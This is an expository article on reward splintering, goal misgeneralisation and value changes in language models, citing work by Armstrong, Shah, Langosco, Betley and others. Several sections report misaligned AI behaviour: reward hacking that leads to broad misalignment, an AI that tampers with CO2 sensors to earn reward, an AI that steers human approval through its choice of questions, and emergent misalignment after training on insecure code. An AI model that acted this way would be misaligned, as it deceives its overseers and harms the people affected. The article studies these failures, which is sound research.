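As long as every object is a rube or a blegg, all these rewards agree, and adding features to the model does no harm. The mixture in the bottom row works even when the machine can see only colour, because the machine can infer from other objects it has encountered that a red one is almost certainly a smooth, dark cube, and so count it as 1. The reward splinters once the model allows for a furry red cube. If the machine could repaint objects, it would also earn the most under the bottom row's reward by painting every rube blue.

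The same rewards were already aliased in the training data. Aliasing depends only on the training examples, but splintering also depends on which new cases are possible in the richer model.

The order in which a model changes can hide an ambiguity in its reward. Suppose a machine that detects only colour learns to count red objects from examples of red cubes (rubes) and blue eggs (bleggs). It then moves to a world where colour and shape vary independently, and continues to count red objects. When it later gains the ability to detect shape, its most recent model gives no indication that the original reward might have been for cubes. If it had gained that ability before the move, counting cubes would have fitted the original labels just as well as counting red objects. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model with the original training conditions, not with the most recent revision.

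Physical concepts can splinter too, and one of Armstrong's examples is "total rest mass". In Newtonian mechanics, the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts, and collisions do not change it. In special relativity, if two one-kilogram lumps meet head-on, each at 60% of the speed of light, and stick together, the combined lump has a rest mass of 2.5 kilograms. "Total rest mass" could mean the sum of the separate rest masses, which rises from 2 to 2.5 kilograms in the collision. It could also mean the rest mass of the pair as one system, which is 2.5 kilograms throughout. For lumps moving at 30 metres per second, the two readings differ by about five parts in a thousand trillion. An agent rewarded for increasing total rest mass would have a reason to arrange fast collisions only under the first reading.

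When an old concept splits into two quantities, physicists keep both and give them different names. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong warns that physics may be a misleading guide, because an old physical concept usually has one clear successor. He suggests this is because the underlying laws are simple and the older concepts approximated them. Temperature is an exception. One of its successors is a quantity in thermodynamics, and another is the feeling of heat or cold. These can differ, as when a metal bench feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature.

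### What counts as natural

The definition of splintering depends heavily on the word "natural". Suppose another ordinary rube arrives at the factory. The rewards "count red objects" and "count red objects except this one" agree on every earlier object but disagree on the new one. Unless "natural" rules out rewards like the second, any new object would count as splintering any reward.

Armstrong requires a natural refactoring to be simple to express in the model's features, but whether it is simple depends on which features the model has. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with "grue", which applies to things observed before some date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Someone whose basic words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a more complicated definition, with a date in it, for "green". Armstrong notes a milder version of this problem,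 in which simplicity depends on whether the model contains temperature or departure from normal temperature.

"Approximately equal" is vague as well. If a factory has a billion rubes and one furry red cube, counting red objects and counting smooth ones gives totals that differ by one part in a billion. Whether the reward has splintered depends on how much error someone will accept, so Armstrong prefers to speak of degrees of splintering.

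*Reward splintering for AI design* proposes a measure of degree. Each candidate reward R_i gets a weight w_i, which is larger if the reward is simple and fits the labelled examples. If V(R) is the most an agent can expect to earn under reward R, the degree of splintering is

Σ w_i V(R_i) − V(Σ w_i R_i).

Suppose that "count red" and "count smooth" each have a weight of ½, and that a factory can make ten objects. If it can make rubes, which are both red and smooth, it can earn 10 under either reward and 10 under the mixture, so the measure is zero. If it can make only furry red cubes and smooth blue eggs, it can earn 10 under either reward alone but only 5 under the mixture, so the measure is 5. The measure is useful because it ignores disagreements that don't affect the best plan, but the weights still depend on how we choose to measure simplicity.

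Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, challenged Armstrong with the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a record of transactions that keeps growing, so its length is almost always one that nobody has seen before. A wish for a larger bank balance can therefore always be extended so that it reverses when the next block arrives. Armstrong agreed that splintering is constant in this sense, but said that only a limited set of extensions is useful or acceptable. He suggested averaging over the strange ones, since for every extension in which someone suddenly stops valuing human life, there is another in which they value it twice as much. Filan replied that averaging a value with its exact opposite leaves no value.

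Armstrong then appealed to simplicity, to the absence of such reversals in people's other values, and to what people say when asked how their values should change. These grounds are sensible, but they come from knowledge of human beings rather than the formalism. Armstrong's definition also has no test comparable to the one for naturalness in physics. Naturalness is vague too, but it is a claim about the size of numbers, and physicists can test it against the next correction.

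### Settled and unsettled values

When a reward splinters, people may know what they want but have communicated it badly. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman called Alice who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she thinks the building is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

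Rane and colleagues tested this with computer mazes in which some walls had passable notches. In one scenario, the simulated walker preferred a pink goal but did not understand notches, so it reached that goal in only one of three mazes. A standard method for learning rewards from behaviour confidently inferred that the walker preferred the yellow goal. A method that also inferred what the walker understood got the preference right. When 100 people watched the same routes, their judgements were closer to those of the second method.

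Alice's preference is settled, so the right kind of feedback will reveal it. Observing a hundred more trips to the restaurant would only strengthen the mistake. We could correct it by asking her, or by watching her in a part of the city where she can see a way to both.

Stuart Armstrong's scenario of an AI chief executive includes a value that is not settled. A company trains the AI on good and bad business decisions and their effects on the share price. The AI has the company make partly sentient teddy bears, grown in part from cloned human brain tissue, that serve as companions and personal assistants. Shareholders receive prototypes at the annual meeting. The AI has planned what follows. The public objects, the government bans further production and the company closes, leaving the shareholders with the only such bears in existence. The bears bring them prestige, listen sympathetically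 and manage their online accounts so well that the shareholders become more popular.

Two concepts splinter in this story. In training, a higher share price and a benefit to shareholders went together, but now the shares are worthless and the shareholders have gained something else. That is surprising but not morally new, and one could try to put a value on the bears and compare it with the loss. Whether anyone should make such bears is a new moral question, because few people have considered it. Armstrong feels uneasy about the human tissue, but observes that people keep pets, which are also less sentient than humans, and would want to know whether the bears can suffer. He thinks he could decide either way, and that much may depend on which analogy comes to mind first.

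More feedback does not help in the same way here. Suppose 70% of people approve of the bears when an interviewer mentions pets before asking, and 30% when the interviewer mentions human tissue instead. Increasing each sample from a thousand people to a million would cut the margin of error from about three percentage points to a tenth of one, but the 40-point gap would remain. Comparing the two surveys could show that opinion is unsettled, which is worth knowing, but neither survey measures a preference people held before the interview.

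People can still settle such a question by discussing it, but whoever frames the discussion influences the answer. *Reward splintering for AI design* considers an AI that can predict how people will answer each question it might ask. If different questions lead to different rewards, the AI in effect chooses its own reward and gets people to approve it. Training the AI to avoid manipulative questions would help for a while, but its choice of questions could eventually influence what people judge to be manipulative too. Caution and asking for guidance, the usual responses to a splintered reward, therefore work better for Alice's preference than for the bears.

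Historical values show the same pattern. Armstrong, in *"Generalised" models*, lists honour, the protection of women and happiness as moral concerns of the past, present and future. He argues elsewhere that honour has already splintered, since it has variously meant reputation, chastity, vengeance, personal integrity and nobility of soul. People in societies that prized honour would mostly have felt it was one well-defined thing. If Homer could have programmed an AI to increase people's honour, later programmers could not have repaired the instruction just by finding out what he meant. He may never have had to decide between integrity and reputation where they conflict.

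Armstrong also gives the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. Being Croatian was compatible with Yugoslav nationalism while Yugoslavia remained united, but in 1991 Croatia declared independence and fought the Yugoslav army. The person's loyalties may have been strong in 1985 without determining which one they would give up.

Happiness may be one concept that stops applying. *Reward splintering for AI design* treats it as a bundle of features that usually occur together, including good moods, smiles, certain brain chemicals and a continuous sense of identity. A person who cannot form new memories has some of these features and lacks others. Calling that person's state something other than happiness does little harm if the aim is only to describe the world. But if an AI whose goal is to increase happiness doesn't count that state as happiness,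 it may sacrifice the person's wellbeing to other aims.

People's values can conflict even after each person has settled their own. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, warn that AI systems which overlook lasting moral diversity could provoke resistance and erode trust. If one community has firmly decided in favour of the bears and another against them, feedback will record both views accurately, but the designer will still need a way to choose or compromise between them.

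### Open texture

In 1945 Friedrich Waismann argued that most empirical concepts have an open texture, meaning that no definition covers every circumstance that might arise. His examples, as Zeifert recounts in *Rethinking Hart*, include a gigantic cat, a friend who disappears, and radioactive gold. If a creature that had always looked and behaved like a cat grew enormous, people would not know whether to call it a strange cat or a new species. Waismann was arguing against the theory that a statement is meaningful only if observations could conclusively verify it. Margalit explains in *Open Texture* that no set of rules can settle how a term applies in every situation, because nobody can imagine every situation in advance.

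According to *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle*, open texture is the possibility of future vagueness, and more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. For example, "tall" is vague, but a clothing company can remove the borderline cases by defining it as over 185 centimetres. That rule would not help with a customer whose height changed by the hour. Shapiro (2025) adds that cases of open texture typically arise unexpectedly, unlike the borderline cases in a series of people each a millimetre taller than the last.

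*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. Someone who hesitates over the gigantic cat may lack information, such as whether it can breed with ordinary cats, or may have all the information and still lack a rule for whether to call it a cat. An AI that hesitates over the teddy bears could be in either position. Research into whether the bears suffer would address the missing information, but people might know everything about the bears and still disagree about whether to make them.

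Franklin and colleagues hold that only concepts with a mathematical formulation are immune to splintering. Even if the formulation is immune, the idea behind it may still splinter. A finite collection that contains everything in another, plus something more, is always larger. When mathematicians turned to infinite collections, they found they could pair the whole numbers one to one with the even numbers, although the whole numbers also include the odd ones. They had to decide which property would define "the same size", and they chose the pairing.

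### Moral theories in extreme cases

In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, Alexander (2018) describes how concepts that agree in ordinary cases diverge in extreme ones. People with the strongest arms also have strong grips, but the strongest arm and the strongest grip usually belong to different people. Measures of happiness diverge in the same way. By Alexander's account, Scandinavian countries come first in surveys where people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries where they report positive emotions, and African countries where they report how meaningful life is. Everyone can agree that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain, and a child could learn the word "happy" from such cases without learning how to weigh life ratings against emotions.

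Moral theories diverge more sharply than measures of strength do. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on wellbeing, agree with religious believers and defenders of individual rights that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But if someone gained the power to turn all matter into nervous tissue that feels pleasure, then under a simple utilitarian theory they should do it, and many religious believers would find the result abominable. The person with the strongest arm still has a strong grip, but the best outcome under one moral theory is here among the worst under another. Alexander compares the theories to train lines that share a track through San Francisco and then run to opposite ends of the region.

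The conflict can also arise within one person. Many people want to act in ways that satisfy all their moral principles, and in everyday life they usually can. In situations far from everyday life, there may be no such action, and every option then seems wrong. If two moral theories agree on ordinary cases, those cases give no evidence about which theory a person would or should follow in the unusual ones. Two formulas for the area of a rectangle can likewise agree on every square, but measuring other rectangles would show which formula is right, and moral theories have no comparable test.

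Alexander limits this conclusion to people who think that morality depends on human ideas of it. If moral facts exist independently, the extreme cases have right answers, and at least some of the theories are wrong about them. Armstrong thinks the dispute matters little in practice, because both sides can accept that nobody yet has a complete moral system that an AI could use. The dispute does affect what further work could achieve, since people who believe in independent moral facts can hope to discover the answer about the bears, while others will have to construct one.

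People can extend a value without disaster. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong traces a fairly direct line from the statement that all men are created equal to votes for women, which its writers did not intend. He also points to equality before the law, which people built out of many inconsistent feelings about fairness. However, the people who call these extensions successful hold the extended values themselves, and Armstrong acknowledges that judging whether a value has extended well is itself a value judgement.

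### Splintering and leaving the distribution

A model can leave its training distribution without any change to its concepts. Suppose a classifier trains on pictures of black cats and white dogs and learns to go by colour. Shown a white cat, it will answer "dog", even though its features and the rule it applies to them haven't changed. Conversely, a scientist could refine the ideal gas law just by re-examining old measurements. If splintering is a change in the model, it is different from going out of distribution and has different remedies. Engineers can guard against unfamiliar inputs by controlling or monitoring where a system operates, and against harmful revisions by restricting how it learns.

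Armstrong replies that the same methods may help in both cases, and that he cares most about what a system can do once it detects a possible problem. In the interview he places them on a continuum, from a car in a new colour to a change in the basic categories of reality. His formalism allows this because adding environments while keeping the same features counts as a refinement. But a person has to make that refinement for the classifier. The human observer's model has separate features for species and colour, so the observer can see that the label "cat" has two possible extensions, while the classifier itself may detect no conflict. The objection therefore seems right about causes, and this matters in practice because a system that checks only for revisions to its own model would miss the white cat.

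One proposed safeguard is to define the reward only on quantities that no revision will remove, such as the readings of particular physical sensors. The reward then keeps its meaning inside the model, but the readings can stop matching what they were supposed to measure. Franklin and colleagues give the example of an AI rewarded for low readings from a network of carbon dioxide sensors. The AI could interfere with the sensors and leave the atmosphere unchanged.

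More broadly, the idea may not explain much. Armstrong has connected almost every problem in AI safety to splintering, and he himself warns that something offered as a solution to every problem solves none of them. He said on AXRP that the formalism may be too general, since it is easy to invent cases where extending a concept succeeds and others where it fails, and that it may be useful only as an aid to thought. Machine learning also already has a similar concept, underspecification, which Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad try to recognise and address in *Predicting is not Understanding*.

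Splintering goes beyond underspecification by following one goal through a change of concepts and by allowing that people may have no settled answer either. It has also led to at least one practical observation, that unlabelled data can show which features are worth considering. Armstrong's group studied images in which one handwritten digit sits above another, always two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but any small stretch of a curve would also distinguish the two classes, so there are hundreds of candidate features. Unlabelled images of a zero above a one narrow the candidates by showing that the two digits can vary separately. If the unlabelled images instead mixed the left and right halves of digits, other features would matter. The formalism does not yet predict which concepts will splinter, or when, before the new cases appear.

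### Whether capable learners share concepts

Splintering would be less dangerous if any capable learner arrived at much the same concepts as people. John Wentworth explores this possibility in his research programme, the subject of AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, most learners will find the same summaries, such as the temperature of a gas instead of the position of every molecule, because of how the world is structured.

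One thought experiment imagines an AI that models everything as quantum fields and is rewarded for predicting what a human overseer will approve. While the overseer is in the room, feedback corrects any mistake. When the overseer leaves, the AI has to rely on an internal stand-in for approval, and it might have learned to predict sound waves in one part of the room instead of a person's opinions. A possible answer is that an AI that had also learned to predict books would have had plenty of practice working out people's opinions from its fields. It would then probably contain a usable concept of approval, but the reward would not necessarily be attached to that concept.

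Armstrong takes an intermediate view in his interview. An AI trained on videos of happy people might conclude that its goal is to produce such videos, since that goal fits the training data perfectly. He strongly believes, but has not proved, that an AI with a good model of the world would also find "make actual people happy" fairly easily, and far more easily than a goal linked to share prices or the moons of Jupiter. He thinks getting the right extension onto the list of candidates is harder than choosing it from the list.

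*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that the answer depends on the type of concept. For everyday objects such as dogs and chairs, the features people use may be close to the best available, so more capable systems would probably use them too. In fundamental physics and mathematics, people have repeatedly replaced their own concepts with better ones, and an AI that surpassed them would probably do the same. The third type is concepts invented for a purpose, such as the pawn in chess. A learner would have no reason to form the concept of a pawn unless it had encountered chess.

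Honour and legal equality are arguably more like the pawn than the dog, because they grew out of particular human practices. An AI that learns from human writing will read about those practices constantly, so it may well acquire the concepts anyway. If it did, it would know how people use "honour" and "happiness" in all the cases they have discussed, but find no agreed answer about the teddy bears.

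## Goals that generalise wrongly while skill survives

An agent can have a concept and still pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changes each episode, in a simulated world full of obstacles. In training, the agent was often accompanied by an expert bot that visited the spheres correctly, so it could do well by following the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order. The agent avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before but followed the anti-expert and kept incurring penalties, even though its inputs included the reward it had just received. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

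Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal. For example, an agent in training earned the same reward for following its partner as for visiting spheres in the right order, because every partner was an expert.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from both lost skill and a badly written reward. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded the agent for staying close to the bot, following the anti-expert would have earned a high score. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that measuring the training reward in the new conditions distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from a badly written reward.

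| Failure | Competent in the new conditions? | Training reward earned there |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | No | Low |
| Badly written reward | Yes | High |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Yes | Low |

A system can have both a bad reward and a misgeneralised goal, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, since an agent may learn a distorted version of a goal that was wrong to begin with.

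Skill and goal can therefore have different regimes of validity. The sphere agent could navigate with any partner, but its goal was right only with partners that knew the order. The danger is greater when the skill's regime is wider than the goal's, because an agent whose skill fails first may cause accidents but can't work steadily towards a bad result. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of the world and a learned reward. A better world model makes the agent less likely to blunder in new conditions, but if the learned reward is biased, it also makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

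The two founding papers define "competent" differently. Shah and colleagues require that the agent could do the intended task in the new conditions after a little tuning. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent's path be better explained by the pursuit of some reward than by a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a reward, and 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and got lost. Both definitions concern behaviour, so neither requires the agent to represent a goal internally.

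### The coin and the wall

Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated this failure in deep reinforcement learning. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of an automatically generated level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and in the training levels it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

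"Go right" and "go to the wall" would both explain this behaviour, so the researchers made the end wall permeable to distinguish them. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The network also contained a critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimates were highest beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic had therefore learned the wall as a substitute for the coin, while the part of the network that chose actions had learned to go right.

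Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A similar problem was harder to fix in another game, where a mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

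An agent can also leave the regime in which its learned goal works while the rules of the game stay the same. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which gave no reward but destroyed a monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present throughout. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had encountered periods without monsters, and it switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

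### When separating cases are rare

In these games the true goal and its substitute agreed in all or nearly all of training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. A level is one configuration of the environment, such as a maze with the cheese in a particular square. The true goal is the intended reward, and the proxy goal is the reward it might be confused with.

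A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal scores more than C below the best possible score on the true goal. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

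Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the proxy goal conflicts with the true goal on 1% of training levels (α) and 90% of deployment levels (β). Suppose also that pursuing the proxy goal on those levels can lower the score by more than 0.5 (C). A policy that always pursues the proxy goal is perfect on the other 99% of training levels, so its average training score is at most 0.01 below the best. In deployment, its average score can be more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 below the best. If training can stop at any policy within 0.01 of the best score, it may stop at this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that whenever α is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, some policy within that shortfall pursues the proxy goal in deployment.

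When α is zero, the two goals are aliased. When α is small but positive, the data favour the true goal only weakly. The theorem shows that training could end with the proxy goal, but not how likely that is.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, offer a reason to expect it. In Bayesian inference, a simple solution with a slightly higher loss can be more probable than a complex, accurate one until there are enough data. With n examples, the log-odds in favour of the simple solution are approximately

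(extra complexity of the accurate solution) × log n − (extra loss of the simple one) × n.

If the extra complexity is 10 and the extra loss is 0.01, the simple solution is favoured up to about 9,100 examples. If the cases that separate the two solutions are ten times rarer, the extra loss falls to 0.001 and the simple solution is favoured up to about 117,000 examples. Networks do not train by exact Bayesian inference, so these numbers only illustrate how a simple goal could persist despite evidence against it.

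### Searching for the levels that separate the goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing which levels the agent trains on. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible score on that level minus the agent's score. In minimax regret training, an adversary looks for levels with high regret while the agent learns to reduce it. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary places the cheese away from the corner until the mouse no longer does so.

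Regret is a better target for the adversary than a low score. An adversary that looked for low scores could choose mazes in which the cheese is walled off, where every policy scores zero and the mouse learns nothing. Regret in those mazes is also zero, so an adversary that maximises regret wouldn't choose them.

The guarantee follows because the agent can observe which level it is in, so one policy could in principle have zero regret on every level. A policy within 0.01 of that ideal on every level has an average regret of at most 0.01 on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. This holds however rare the distinguishing levels were in the original training set.

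Real adversaries are less thorough. In three maze games, training on randomly drawn levels produced the wrong goal until levels that distinguish it from the intended goal made up about 10% of training in two games and 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded when these levels made up 1% of training. The strongest method, which edited levels and used the exact best score for each, succeeded in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

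The exact best possible score came from a program written for the games. Without that program, the method estimated the best possible score from the agent's highest score so far on a level. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, this made the strongest method worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels in that game had few chests, so the agent rarely got a high score by luck. The estimates were therefore too low, and the adversary passed over those levels.

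The approach assumes that the adversary can reach distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. Both assumptions are reasonable for cheese in a maze. They are less reasonable in an example from Shah and colleagues, in which an assistant is trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange its user's social life. The assistant might learn to book restaurants rather than arrange whatever kind of meeting the user prefers. A simulator would not have produced a pandemic unless someone had designed it to include one, and many such features always stay fixed throughout training.

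Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to train a *CoinRun* agent in new levels without supplying a reward there. The agent, ACE, first trained in levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere and compared its observations with the situations that had earned reward before. This produced two candidate rewards, corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person shown one picture for each could choose between them with a single bit of feedback. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

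| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.7% |

The coin often lies in the path of an agent that runs right, so 55.5% is the baseline for comparison. Unlike the standard agent, ACE also turned back for a coin it had passed. ACE still missed the coin in 28% of levels, although the paper calls the CoinRun problem solved. It is hard to tell whether those misses came from its goal or its skill without the score of an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels. The algorithm is proprietary, and the test covered one game. ACE also had to spend time in the new conditions before its goal improved, which would be a problem if early mistakes were serious.

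### How training history shapes a goal

Modern AI systems go through several stages of training with different objectives, so a goal learned in one stage may affect the next. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with agents that learned to find an object in 8-by-8 mazes. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of every agent on each of eight red or black objects, which gave 108 agents for a first analysis. Another 190 agents, trained with a second, unrewarded object present, brought the total to 298.

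Each test put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The objects came from a set of 24, some of which had a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal. Each agent had 100 attempts at each of the 276 possible pairs.

Training did not determine how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and used the difference between two scores as the strength of the preference. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted its favourite in the remaining pairs with 89.73% accuracy, excluding near-ties. So an agent that favoured A over B and B over C usually favoured A over C. This accuracy measures how consistent the preferences were, not how well they can be predicted from training history, which is a harder problem.

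Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. There were exceptions. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond was influenced more by red than by the diamond shape. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite preference in their maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It is therefore unsafe to assume that networks prefer shape, even for small maze agents.

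Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature.

To predict such effects, Brown and Young simulate training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million. They call the method latent policy gradients. An object's value to the agent is

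v = φ · Sw,

where φ lists the object's features, w holds the ten numbers, and S is a table of constants recording how readily agents learn each feature and how learning one affects the others. In a maze with only that object, the chance that the agent goes to it is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Each simulated stage adjusts w to raise the value of that stage's goal, up to a limit. The constants fitted to the real agents put the limit at 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% chance.

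If w starts at zero and every stage runs to its limit, those constants determine the value of each feature after different histories.

| Feature | Red diamond only | Red cross only | Red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.80 | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| Diamond | 0.63 | −0.05 | 0.60 |
| Cross | −0.20 | 0.97 | 0.36 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The second stage has to add only 0.83, and part of that goes to the value of red, so crosses gain much less than they would in a new agent. Although the agent's most recent goal was a cross, the model predicts that it will choose a blue diamond over a blue cross in 56% of the cases where it chooses either, compared with 27% for an agent trained only on the red cross.

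With one set of 57 constants for all 298 agents, the method correctly predicted which object an agent favoured 87.71% of the time, or 79.03% when Brown and Young rescaled the predictions to leave out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures are for the agents used to fit the constants. In a stricter test, which held out a quarter of the training histories at a time, the divergence between predicted and actual choices was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for guessing. Ignoring the order of the training stages raised this error only to 0.155, but ignoring the first stage raised it to 0.207, so what an agent had trained on mattered far more than the order.

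Experiments in a toy maze can show that wrong goals follow regular patterns and that the last stage of training does not determine them alone, but not which patterns hold elsewhere. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one run per agent. They also knew every feature in advance, because they had built the objects from a short list of colours and shapes, whereas nobody has a comparable list for the goals of a language model. They could fit the constants only by using the out-of-distribution choices of many agents.

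### Values in language models

When a language model behaves badly, its values may have left their regime of validity, or further training may have changed them. If the same network behaves well on familiar inputs and badly on new ones, its values have left their regime. Training has changed them if the model answered the same inputs well before further training and badly afterward.

Shah and colleagues report a harmless example of a goal failing outside its regime. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then evaluates an expression. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked "What's 6?" It had picked up the goal of asking at least one question before answering. This happened without any change to its weights,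 and it still did the arithmetic correctly.

A more serious possible example is InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop although OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. If its training included few harmful requests, giving informative answers would have earned about as much reward as pursuing the intended goal. But OpenAI had told the people rating answers during training to put helpfulness first, so the reward may have favoured the advice, and Shah and colleagues leave open whether the model learned the wrong goal.

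The most discussed recent results are of the other kind. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which *Nature* published in revised form in 2026, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the rate of such answers at about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar effect from risky financial advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from zero to 40.7%.

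Here the training changed the values. The case doesn't fit the definition of goal misgeneralisation, because the training examples called for insecure code. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) accordingly lists emergent misalignment and goal misgeneralisation as separate kinds of unintended generalisation. The concept of honesty seems to have survived in the Llama model. When the researchers shifted its activations along an honesty direction taken from the original model, the share of misaligned responses fell to between 21% and 24%.

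Reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend, can have the same effect. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) credits MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) with showing that it led to broad misalignment in production reinforcement learning, the kind of training a developer uses for its products. This route is more worrying because nobody has to choose harmful examples. Here too, training altered the model's values, and the change began with a flaw in the reward.

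When training changes a model's values, the change can weaken on inputs far from the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, trained six models on harmful advice or insecure code and asked them 822 varied questions. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each question lay from the centre of the harmful data. Answers tended to be less harmful the further the question was from that centre, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. Before the harmful training there was almost no relation. Changing only the format of the data, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%.

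This comes close to predicting where a change in values will apply before the change is made. The prediction is less precise than the correlation suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of questions at similar distances and chose the layer that gave the best result. The scores also came from a language model whose ratings correlated at only 0.60 with a person's. The finding is still evidence against the idea that harmful training simply gives a model a villainous character everywhere. In one model, the internal directions linked to bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), while those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

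An altered value is harder to find when it affects a model's behaviour only on a limited range of prompts. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which models stopped showing misalignment on general tests after developers' usual repairs, such as mixing in harmless data or adding benign training afterwards. The models still showed it on prompts that resembled the original harmful training.

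Training on good values also has side effects. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. They trained four base models on single values and tested them in 11,188 scenarios that forced a choice between two values. Training consistently strengthened the intended value in these new scenarios, which is some evidence that trained values carry over, but it also changed how often the models acted on other values. They score each side effect as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. A model that went from acting on fairness 60% of the time to 70% would score 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and one that fell from 60% to 45% would score −0.15/0.6 = −0.25.

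Written descriptions of two values barely predicted how training on one would affect the other (correlation 0.05). Comparing the activations the values produced in use predicted this better (0.45), though the highest correlation such a method could have reached was about 0.89. Two values that sound alike may therefore behave quite differently in training, and a developer who reads a list of values will miss most of the interactions.

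In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a case in which skill clearly survives. They taught a small language model two roles. One answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse. The model then adopted each role about half the time. When they next rewarded correct answers to A questions, accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label.

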